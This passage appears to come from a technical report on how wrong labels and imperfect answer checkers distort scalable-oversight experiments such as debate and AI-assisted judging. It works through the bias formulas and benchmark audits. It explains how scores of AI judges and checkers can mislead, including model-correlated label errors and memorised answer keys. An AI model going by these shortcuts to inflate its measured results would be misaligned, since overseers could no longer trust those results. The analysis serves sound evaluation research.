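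The formula for a difference between groups appeared soon afterwards. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, attribute it to a 1956 paper by Rubin and co-workers:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ),

where φ is the share of sick people recorded as healthy and θ is the share of healthy people recorded as sick. Replace "sick" with "answered correctly" and the factor is J, because 1 − φ is the scorer's sensitivity and 1 − θ its specificity.

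The formula requires that φ and θ are the same in both groups and that nobody is in the wrong group. Oversight experiments usually meet the second condition because the experimenter assigns the arms. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is an exception because it sorted judges by initial belief. Gullen and colleagues worked out what happens when both classifications contain errors. If the groups are equal in size and all four error rates are 0.10, the factor falls from 0.80 to 0.64. This result assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated, but in a debate experiment a single wrong label could both put a judge in the wrong group and reverse the score. Gullen and colleagues doubted that any simple formula covers such cases.

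They concluded from their assumptions that misclassification never makes the expected difference larger than the real one, and that it never reverses the direction if each error rate is below 50%. Many researchers have since used the rule of thumb that noise only makes the estimate conservative. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* warns against this rule with examples in which the error rates are only approximately equal between the groups and the bias need not be towards zero.

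The bias identity shows that a small change in which items a method gets right can make its measured gain twice the true gain. Suppose that on a two-option test with 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabelled, the baseline has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the method 0.82. Under independent noise, the baseline would truly get 80 of the mislabelled items right and the method 82, and the measured gain would be 0.016, slightly below the true gain of 0.02. If the method instead gets 70 of them right, 12 fewer, with its true accuracy unchanged, the measured gain is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04.

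### The ceiling at 1 − *e*

A perfect judge has *R* = 1 and *M* = 0, so the identity gives a measured accuracy of 1 − *e* for every kind of noise. Toner and Storkey illustrate this with eight pictures from a collection of chihuahua photographs gathered automatically from the web. Four of the pictures show muffins, so a classifier that recognises every chihuahua and every muffin scores 50%.

In an oversight experiment, the ceiling created by wrong labels can look like a limit of the method. For example, researchers might test debate on free-answer questions with four successively stronger pairs of debaters and measure judge accuracies of 0.84, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90. They might conclude that debate stops helping at 90%. But if a tenth of the labels are wrong and the noise is independent, the true accuracies are about 0.93, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00, and the method has stopped improving because the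 judge is already right on essentially every question. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct. The low physics scores that Ansari and colleagues audited could have been misread in a similar way.

Statistical tests for a plateau do not explain why scores stopped rising either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and perform close to the highest level observed on that benchmark. If they are indistinguishable at a lower level, it calls this stagnation. These definitions identify benchmarks that no longer separate the best models, but a benchmark can meet the definition of saturation at 90% either because some of its labels are wrong or because all the models fail the same hard questions.

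The gap between a measured score and 1 can include real failures as well as label noise, even when the score is exactly 1 − *e*. With 1,000 free-answer items and 100 wrong labels, a judge could fail 30 of the 900 correctly labelled items, match the wrong label on 30 of the 100 mislabelled items, and still score 0.90, the same as a perfect judge.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their fifteen older benchmarks largely to look for failures of this kind. Developers had stopped using many of these benchmarks because models scored around 95% and the remaining errors seemed to be label noise. Noise did account for more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model available in January 2025 scored 100%. Most models failed a question that asked whether the pen or the coffee got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Some failures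 followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

An arm can also score above 1 − *e*, but only by matching wrong labels. If it gets all 900 correctly labelled items right and matches 60 of the 100 wrong labels, its measured accuracy is 0.96, six points above the 0.90 a perfect judge would score. Its true accuracy is at most 0.94.

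### When the checker errs in one direction

Using the attenuation factor means treating all correct judgments alike. This is inaccurate when a judge accepts or rejects proposed solutions and the answer checker rejects correct solutions at a different rate than it accepts incorrect ones, as rule-based mathematics checkers do.

Consider a checker with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 1, and a set of solutions of which half are truly correct. The checker wrongly marks a tenth of the correct half as incorrect, so *e* = 0.05. Let *s* be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and *t* the share of wrong ones that the judge rejects. The true accuracy is 0.5*s* + 0.5*t*. All the mislabelled items are right solutions, so *R* = *s* and *M* = 1 − *s*. The identity then gives

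*m* = 0.5*s* + 0.5*t* − 0.05(2*s* − 1) = 0.4*s* + 0.5*t* + 0.05.

The coefficient of *t* is unchanged, but the coefficient of *s* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The experiment therefore measures the full improvement in rejecting wrong solutions, but only 80% of the improvement in accepting right ones.

| Judge | Accepts right solutions | Rejects wrong solutions | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
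| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Better at rejecting | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Better at accepting | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| More suspicious | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The more suspicious judge is slightly worse than the baseline but appears slightly better. This could easily matter for debate, since a critic who keeps raising possible errors may make a judge more reluctant to accept anything. The noise in this example is independent in that the checker's mistakes do not depend on which right solutions the judge accepts. The sign of a small gain can still change, because the two arms differ in their mix of correct acceptances and correct rejections, and the checker marks these as correct at different rates.

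One remedy is to score the judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate among solutions marked correct and the rejection rate among solutions marked incorrect. In this example, that average equals 0.909 times the true one plus a constant, so improvements of both kinds shrink equally. The more suspicious judge then scores 0.009 below the baseline, close to the true difference of 0.01. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) reports a proof that, among measures that depend only on the two error rates, balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) is the only one whose best classifier stays the best under this type of noise, whatever the noise rates and the proportions of the two classes. The macro-F1 score that Elasky and colleagues use has no such guarantee.

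When an experiment scores a model's own answers and the checker never accepts a wrong one, each arm's measured accuracy is its true accuracy times the checker's sensitivity. The difference between the arms shrinks, but their ratio does not change. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows this for a hypothetical drug trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others truly improve. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and perfect specificity, the recorded rates would be 72% and 36%, and the ratio would still be 2. With perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, the rates would be 81% and 43%, and the ratio would drop to 1.88.

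Programming tests mostly make the opposite error and accept some wrong programs. This reverses the earlier result for a judge of programs. The experiment measures the full gain when the judge gets better at accepting right programs, but understates the gain when it gets better at rejecting wrong ones. A critic is mainly supposed to help find hidden bugs, so these tests understate its most important benefit.

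False acceptances are especially harmful when correct solutions are rare. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* examined realistic error rates in medical screening and attributed most of the bias to false positives, especially to differences in the false positive rate between groups. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, calculated how diagnostic errors would change the number of patients needed for a genetic study of Alzheimer's disease, assuming that 2% of people have the disease. If doctors wrongly diagnosed 1% of healthy people, the study would need 921 patients instead of 486. Missing 1% of the real cases would barely change the number needed.

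The same arithmetic applies when experimenters pick solutions by their recorded verdict, for example to pair a "correct" program with an "incorrect" one for a debate. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 2% of its attempts and the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs. For every 10,000 attempts, the tests accept 200 right programs and 98 wrong ones. About a third of the "correct" programs in the debates would therefore be wrong, even though the tests misjudged fewer than 1% of all attempts.

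### The cost in sample size

Attenuation also makes real gains harder to detect. The calculation is simplest when both arms answer the same two-option items. If both arms give the same judgment on an item, they both win or both lose the point, so only the discordant items can separate them. With *n* items and a discordant share *d*, there are *nd* such items, and the method's wins minus the baseline's wins come to *n* times the gain. If there were no real gain, each discordant item would be like a coin toss, and this difference would have a standard deviation of √(*nd*). The strength of the evidence is therefore

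*z* = *n* × gain / √(*nd*) = gain × √(*n*/*d*).

A wrong label changes which arm wins a discordant item but not whether the item is discordant, so *d* stays the same. Independent label errors at rate *e* multiply the expected gain, and therefore *z*, by 1 − 2*e*. Because *z* grows with the square root of *n*, restoring *z* to its original value takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many items. That is 1.23 times as many at an error rate of 5%, 1.56 times at 10% and 2.78 times at 20%.

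For example, on a test of 400 items with 120 discordant ones, a method that wins 72 and loses 48 has a gain of 0.06 and a *z* of 24/√120 = 2.19, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With a label error rate of 10%, the expected difference between wins and losses falls from 24 to 19.2, and *z* falls to 1.75, below the threshold. The experiment would need 625 items to bring *z* back to 2.19.

If the two arms answer separate samples of items, label noise usually increases the number of items needed by a larger factor. Noise moves measured accuracies towards 50%, where scores vary most from sample to sample. For the earlier rise from 0.70 to 0.90, the factor is about 1.94 instead of 1.56.

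More clever analysis of the same labels cannot remove this cost. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) considers two classifiers, one of which is always right, and asks how many noisy labels it takes to tell which. The classifiers disagree on a share Δ of items, and the noise is independent and symmetric. The paper proves that every decision rule can be wrong at least a quarter of the time if

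*n* × Δ × (1 − 2*e*) × ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*] ≤ 1/2.

With 5% disagreement, the bound covers any test of up to 123 items at an error rate of 0.40 and up to 498 items at 0.45. This increase in the error rate halves 1 − 2*e* and so roughly quadruples the minimum number of items, as the factor 1/(1 − 2*e*)² implies. The bound is weak at the lower error rates typical of oversight datasets, so it mainly confirms that a larger test is unavoidable when labels are very noisy.

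If two arms are truly equal, independent label noise leaves their expected scores equal, so a significance test still raises false alarms at the intended rate. Edwards and colleagues credit Bross with this result and with the finding that misclassification always reduces a test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. In their own simulations, false-alarm rates were within 0.002 of the intended rates.

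The severity of the loss depends on the error rates. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues, in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, call the effect of low sensitivity and specificity potentially "catastrophic", and warn that it may be dramatic if these change even slightly as the underlying rate changes. The loss is milder in a more recent trial design. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a planned trial of 2,512 patients in which a program reads medical notes and decides whether a certain conversation took place, much as an answer checker decides whether an answer is right. With perfect classification, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.60, and the detectable difference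 rises to roughly 5.4/0.60 = 9 points. The trial could still detect a large effect, but many oversight gains are smaller than 9 points.

### The worst case

All these factors depend on assumptions about the noise. One can also bound the error in a measured gain without those assumptions, using only the label error rate and the share of discordant items.

For a single item, let *x* be the method's true score minus the baseline's, and *y* the same difference in recorded scores. Each is 1, 0 or −1. If the item is correctly labelled, the two scorings agree and *y* = *x*. If the arms give the same judgment, both differences are 0. So *y* can differ from *x* only on items that are both mislabelled and discordant, and there it can differ by at most 2. The share of such items cannot exceed *e*, and it cannot exceed the discordant share *d*. Averaging over the test gives

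|measured gain − true gain| ≤ 2 × min(*e*, *d*).

Wrong labels can shift a measured gain by twice the share of mislabelled items. Suppose that a method and its baseline disagree on 10% of the items in a two-option test, that the method is right on all of these, and that the labels are wrong on exactly these items. The true gain is +0.10, but the measured gain is −0.10.

For the earlier measured gain of 0.16 with *e* = 0.10, the bound allows any true gain from −0.04 to 0.36. Experimenters can narrow this range by counting discordant items, those on which the arms disagree, which requires no labels. If the arms disagreed on only 20% of the items, the true gain cannot be above 0.20. This count cannot rule out a negative true gain, because that would require a measured gain above 2*d*, and a measured gain never exceeds *d*, the share of discordant items. Without further assumptions, the sign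 of the true gain is certain only if the measured gain exceeds 2*e*. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty. If all of these were mislabelled, the measured gain would have to exceed 13 points for the sign to be certain.

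## What happens when labels are worse on harder problems?

The attenuation formula assumes that wrong labels are equally likely on easy and hard items. Often they are more common on harder items, a pattern called difficulty-dependent noise. Scoring is then least reliable on the items where an oversight method should help most, since a judge who is already right needs no help.

### Why error rates rise with difficulty

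Checking a reference answer usually means solving the problem again. Any numerate adult can do this for the apple question, but the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist in the right field several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Very few people have both the skill and the time to check those answers.

Harder problems also tend to have more complicated answers. The answer to a grade-school problem is usually a whole number, but the answer to an Olympiad problem may be a formula with many equivalent forms, and a checker has to recognise all of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automated checking. In one, reference answers were rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, and four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In another, general-purpose language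 models lost about 20 points of checking accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

Error rates do not always rise with difficulty. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI found slightly fewer faults in the hardest tier than in the rest, but that tier had only 50 problems and the difference could easily be chance. Difficulty also explains only part of which items have errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares models' verdicts with human labels. For six of seven models, the error rate rose steadily with the difficulty the models reported. But adjusting for reported difficulty removed at most 35% of the extra clustering of errors on particular items. The models rated almost every item as easy, so their ratings were probably a poor measure of difficulty.

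### Two checkers on Olympiad problems

The most detailed evidence comes from Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read every problem statement twice. The revised version, Omni-MATH-2, has 647 edited problems and 247 tagged as unsuitable for comparison with one exact answer, because they ask for a proof or an estimate, come with a picture, or are broken.

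Five models answered the 4,181 untagged problems, and two checkers, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, graded every response against the reference answer. The Omni-MATH team had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose. The researchers split the problems into four tiers using the original dataset's difficulty ratings, so the tiers do not depend on which problems the five models failed.

| Model | Accuracy by GPT-5 mini | Accuracy by Omni-Judge | Omni-Judge minus GPT-5 mini, easiest tier | Same, hardest tier |
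|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the checker and third when Omni-Judge was. For an experiment that compares two arms, the important figure is how much the choice of checker changes the difference between their scores. Switching checkers changed the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 by 1.0 point on the easiest tier and by 14.3 points on the hardest.

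To find out which checker was at fault, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the checkers disagreed. Excluding dataset errors, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 cases (96.4%). It mostly misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, GPT-5 wrote (3 + √93)/6, and Omni-Judge marked this wrong. In a harder case, the problem was to find the minimum of a sum. GPT-5 simplified the minimum to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up, while the reference answer left it as a sum of *n* terms. The mathematicians needed a proof, and help from several language models, to confirm that the two were equal.

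The audit covers only GPT-5's answers, so the 96.4% may not hold for the other models. But it does show that two checkers can give similar total scores while disagreeing on many individual answers. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, yet the scores they gave GPT-5 are only a point apart. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

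A better checker cannot fix a wrong reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*², and the reference answer lists four. But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of pairs. GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the reference answer as correct, marked this wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, though for bad reasons. The mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers among the 100 disagreements. Ballon and colleagues did not recheck the reference answers systematically, partly because some of the hardest ones had no ground truth to check against. When both checkers rely on the same wrong answer, they will usually agree, so the differences in the table understate the problem.

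### Checkers without a reference answer

Sensitivity can fall much further when a checker has no reference answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and had the same models judge one another's responses. Gupta and Joshi cite the study's results for GPT-4o, which had no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. GPT-4o judged 5,000 correct responses in each quarter.

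Checkers in this position tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same colours with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o counted only one such ball, got 1/5, and rejected a correct answer of 1/3.

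Specificity showed no consistent trend with difficulty, so Youden's J falls mainly because sensitivity falls. If specificity were 0.60 throughout, J would drop from 0.59 in the easiest quarter to 0.11 in the hardest.

On hard three-option questions, J can be negative. A checker that always picks a wrong option never accepts the right answer, so its sensitivity is 0. It rejects only the wrong answers that differ from its own, which are about half of them, so its specificity is about 0.5 and J is about 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Labels from this checker would make a real improvement appear as a loss. If the checker is instead the judge under test, its weakness on hard problems is a genuine finding about oversight.

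### A gain confined to hard items

For example, a two-option test might have 800 easy items, 2% of them mislabelled, and 200 hard items, 30% of them mislabelled. The baseline and the method are each right on 90% of the easy items. On the hard items, the baseline is right 50% of the time and the method 80%. The true gain over the whole test is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

Suppose that within each group, label errors are independent of which items an arm gets right. Of the 200 hard items, 140 have correct labels and 60 have wrong ones. An arm scores on a wrongly labeled item only when its answer is wrong. The baseline earns 70 points on the correctly labeled items and 30 on the wrongly labeled ones, for a total of 100. The method is wrong less often, so it earns 112 points on the correctly labeled items but only 12 on the others, for a total of 124. The easy items contribute equally to both arms, so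 the measured gain is 24/1,000 = 0.024.

An experimenter who knows only the average label error rate would calculate 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076 and divide the measured gain by 1 − 2 × 0.076 = 0.848. The result is 0.028, still less than half the true gain. Dividing by the factor for the hard items, 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.40, recovers 0.06. In general, for two options,

measured gain = (1 − 2*ē*) × true gain − 2 × cov(*e*, *g*),

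where *ē* is the average label error rate and cov(*e*, *g*) is the covariance, across difficulty levels, between the error rate and the true gain. The average rate accounts only for the first term. In this example the covariance is 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.30 − 0.076 × 0.06 = 0.0134, and the second term removes 0.027 from the gain. If the method had instead raised accuracy on the easy items from 0.90 to 0.975, the true gain would again be 0.06 but the measured gain would be 0.058. Correcting with the average rate would then overshoot, giving 0.068.

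The bias in the gain is not visible in the measured accuracies. The baseline's true accuracy is 0.82 and its measured accuracy is 0.807. Independent noise with the same average rate would have lowered it to 0.771. Difficulty-dependent noise distorts the baseline's accuracy less, because the baseline gets many of the mislabelled items wrong anyway, but it distorts the gain far more. It also makes the gain much harder to detect. Someone planning the test from the average rate would allow for 1/0.848² = 1.39 times as many items as clean labels require, but the experiment needs 1/0.40² = 6.25 times as many.

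A 30% error rate on hard items is high, but lower rates have the same kind of effect. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), which studies how to choose items for labelling, uses a model in which the chance of a wrong label rises linearly with difficulty while the average stays fixed. With an average error rate of 0.10 and an average difficulty of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a wrong label is 0.01 on the easiest items and 0.19 on the hardest. A gain confined to the hardest items would shrink to 62% of its true size, not the 80% calculated from the average error rate.

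When answers are free-form, a grading error that marks correct answers wrong on a hard problem lowers the scores of only the arms that can solve it. The grading error that Epoch AI found in January 2026 had not lowered weaker models' scores, because only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

### Mistaking label noise for a limit of oversight

Suppose debate raises a judge's true accuracy from 0.65 to 0.85 in each of four difficulty tiers, and that label error rates in the tiers are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. On two-option questions, the measured gains will be about 19, 16, 12 and 6 points, even though the true gain is 20 points in every tier. An experiment with perfect labels could produce the same four numbers if the method really did help less on harder problems. Readers would naturally conclude that debate stops helping as problems get harder, which would be a serious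 conclusion because scalable oversight is meant for hard problems.

One check that can help separate these explanations is how often the two arms disagree, which does not depend on the labels. If the arms disagree on only 6% of the hardest items, the true gain there cannot exceed 6 points, and the decline is real. If they disagree on 30%, the decline could be real or an effect of label errors. For example, a true gain of 20 points could consist of 25 wins and 5 losses per 100 items. With a label error rate of 0.35, the expected result would be 18 wins and 12 losses. A method with a true gain of only 6 points could produce the same split with perfect labels.

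A high score by any strong model on the hardest tier also limits how large the label error rate *e* can be. Because of the ceiling at 1 − *e*, a score of 90% implies an error rate of at most about 0.10, unless the model tends to match the wrong labels. If the noise within the tier is independent, a measured gain of 6 points would then correspond to a true gain of at most 6/0.80 = 7.5 points. Experimenters can also keep the items fixed and use weaker judges. This makes the task harder for the judge without changing the labels, so if the gain still shrinks, the decline is more likely to be real.

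The most direct test is to get trusted labels for a random sample of hard items and rescore both arms on them. The sample has to include items the arms apparently got right, because rechecking only the failures would miss wrong judgments that were marked correct.

Zhou and colleagues report a decline of this kind. They kept only the responses that a checker accepted and measured how much this raised the share of correct responses. On the hardest mathematics problems, the increase was at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o did little better than a much smaller model. Much of the decline is probably real, because a checker that gets 1/5 for the ball problem cannot recognise 1/3 as correct. Its exact size is less certain because of how the researchers identified the hard problems.

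### Selecting hard items by model failure

Researchers often build hard tests by keeping the items that current models get wrong. But a model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the label is wrong, so this method concentrates label errors in the test.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 free-answer items are mislabelled and that a model is truly right on 90% of items. It fails 95 of the 950 correctly labelled items. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 mislabelled ones, because a right answer doesn't match the wrong label and a wrong answer seldom does. That gives 145 recorded failures, 50 of them on mislabelled items. Keeping only those 145 items as a "hard" subset raises the label error rate from 5% to 34%, and a perfect method would score only 66% on it.

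If *a* is the model's true accuracy, the mislabelled share of its failures is *e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)], which grows quickly as the model improves.

| True accuracy of the model | Recorded failures per 1,000 items | Share that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 525 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 335 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 145 | 34% |
| 0.99 | about 60 | 84% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset that researchers have relabelled by hand twice. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images that one older model misclassified, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in the main comparison misclassified. If the models had failed independently, practically all of the images that every model misclassified would have been mislabelled, but models also tend to fail on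 the same correctly labelled images. Many of these show several objects, and the label names only one.

Text datasets show signs of the same effect. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), all 17 models failed 188 finance exam questions, 141 of which lacked context needed to answer them. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed. In the three examples it reproduces, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. The paper treats this pattern as a reason to review a question, not as proof of an error, because no clinician independently checked the questions.

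That caution is justified, because models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) ran 16 model configurations three times each on textbook problems. On one problem, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. Replacing the textbook's answer with the majority answer would have introduced a label error.

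Human checking after the selection can remove many of the label errors it introduces. ImageNet-A consists of clear photographs that people picked from those an image classifier had misclassified. Guo had one annotator relabel a sample of them without seeing any model's output, and about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. A test can also remain hard after checking. From 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 models had misclassified, Guo kept the 444 on which both relabellings confirmed that the labelled object was the only one shown. The accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% on the full set to only 44% on the verified images.

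Zhou and colleagues ranked problems by how often models matched the recorded answer, so their hardest quarter probably contains more than its share of wrong labels. If a label is wrong, a response that matches it is also wrong, and a checker is right to reject it. GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of the responses labelled correct in that quarter. If a fifth of those responses were actually wrong and GPT-4o rejected them all, then 20 of the 49 rejections per 100 responses would have been justified. The other 29 would have been wrong rejections, which is 36% of the 80 truly correct responses. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the analysis with difficulty measured without labels, by how much a small model's eight answers to the same problem varied. Checkers still recognised fewer correct responses on harder problems, so the concentration of wrong labels in the hardest quarter may inflate the 49.0% but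 is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

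## What happens when the wrong labels agree with one of the models?

Difficulty-dependent noise still affects both arms equally on items of equal difficulty. Under *model-correlated noise*, one arm tends to agree with the wrong labels or to disagree with them. This can produce a measured gain where there is none, or turn a real gain into a measured loss.

### An invented gain and a reversed one

A hypothetical two-option test has 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabelled. In one experiment, a baseline judge and an AI-assisted judge are equally accurate, but the assisted judge matches 80 of the wrong labels and the baseline matches only 20. In another, the assisted judge is more accurate, but the baseline matches 80 of the wrong labels and the assisted judge matches none.

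| Experiment | Judge | Right on the 900 correctly labelled items | Wrong labels matched, of 100 | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented gain | Baseline | 720 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Invented gain | Assisted | 780 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reversed gain | Baseline | 780 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reversed gain | Better judge | 800 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With two options, the bias identity becomes

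measured gain = true gain + 2*e*(*M*₁ − *M*₀),

where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the shares of wrong labels that the method and the baseline match. The invented gain is 0 + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12, and the reversed one is 0.10 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.80) = −0.06.

A significance test would not reveal that the gain is spurious. With 1,000 items, a measured gain of 0.12 has a *z* of at least 3.8, no matter how often the two arms disagree.

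In the reversed case, the better judge gets 20 more of the correctly labelled items right than the baseline does, and 80 more of the mislabelled ones, but the scoring adds a point for each of the 20 and subtracts a point for each of the 80. On a two-option test, a real gain appears as a loss whenever the method improves on more mislabelled items than correctly labelled ones. This is most likely when the baseline already gets nearly all the correctly labelled items right, because almost all the errors left to fix are then on mislabelled items.

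Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where they used models to mark other models' free-text answers without a reference answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. On the multiple-choice version, scored against the dataset's labels, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. When Qwen2.5-72B marked the free-text answers, it accepted 67% of Llama's and 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family. The two formats are not strictly comparable, but Llama's ten-point lead became a four-point deficit.

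### How labels and models come to share errors

The most direct way for wrong labels to agree with a model is for a model to write or filter them. One benchmark that Land and Bikel audited, RewardBench 2, tests models that score or compare responses. Land and Bikel report that two language models judged each response in its factuality part, and the builders kept a response only if the two agreed.

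Filtering by agreement removes the errors that only one model makes and keeps those that both make. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of two-option items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items and both are right on 81%, so 1/82 = 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong on 5% and right on 85%, so 5/90 = 5.6% of the remaining labels are wrong. A judge built on a similar model would probably agree with many of these wrong labels.

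Benchmark builders can also select for shared errors without letting a model decide any label. JudgeBench, another test for judges, pairs two GPT-4o responses to the same question, one marked correct and one marked incorrect. One question, taken from MMLU-Pro, asks how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro records it as 198.7. One GPT-4o response chose 198.7 and the other 202.7. Both set up the right integral and then more or less guessed its value. JudgeBench could include this question only because GPT-4o had produced the wrong recorded answer at least once, and questions with wrong labels that GPT-4o never matches would drop out.

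A model may also have memorised the answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the full set. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes. One test checked for a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. On that task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced the parameter. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

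In this case, a model can gain an advantage without giving any wrong answers. Suppose two models each write a correct fix for 80% of 500 tasks, including 40 of the 50 tasks whose tests require an undocumented name. One model was never trained on the original fixes, so it fails all 50 and scores 360/500 = 72%. If the other has memorized the required name for 20 of its 40 correct fixes, it scores 380/500 = 76%. The scorer accepts a larger share of the second model's correct fixes, and this difference in sensitivity alone produces a gain of 4 points.

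A third way that wrong labels can come to agree with a model is through a shared misconception, like the misreading that leads to 150 in the apple question. Models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong option. In a legal benchmark described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they did so 87% of the time on average. If whoever writes the answer key also chooses that option, most of the models that got the question wrong will earn a point for it.

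Finally, strong models may be right where the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every generative model in their study disagreed with the recorded answer. They checked these by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 matters of taste. Many came from RM-Bench, whose hard version pairs a very short response labelled better with a long one labelled worse, to test whether a judge is swayed by style. For a question about how to make escargot, the short response was a one-sentence summary and the long one was a full recipe. All the generative models preferred the recipe and were marked wrong.

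### An audit based on what strong models "miss"

Land and Bikel used this last pattern to search for label errors in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain factual questions, and four ask which of several responses is best. Their method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to estimate people's abilities and the properties of test questions together. For each item, they model the probability that a model's answer matches the recorded one as

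*P* = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + exp[−*s*(*θ* − *b*)]),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *s* sets how steeply the curve changes. *L*, the lower asymptote, is the probability for a very weak model, which may be guessing. *U*, the upper asymptote, is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one.

On a correctly labelled item, even a very hard one, stronger models should do better, so *U* should be near 1. On a mislabelled item, weak models sometimes match the wrong label by chance or by mistake, while stronger models find the right answer more often and are marked wrong, so the curve falls towards 0 as ability rises.

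To tell these cases apart, Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve twice, with *U* fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and compared how well the two curves fit the results. They had already estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items that broadly agreed with the overall ranking, which kept most of the suspicious items from distorting the scale. Of the 19,164 items they could test, 874 (about 5%) fit the falling curve better.

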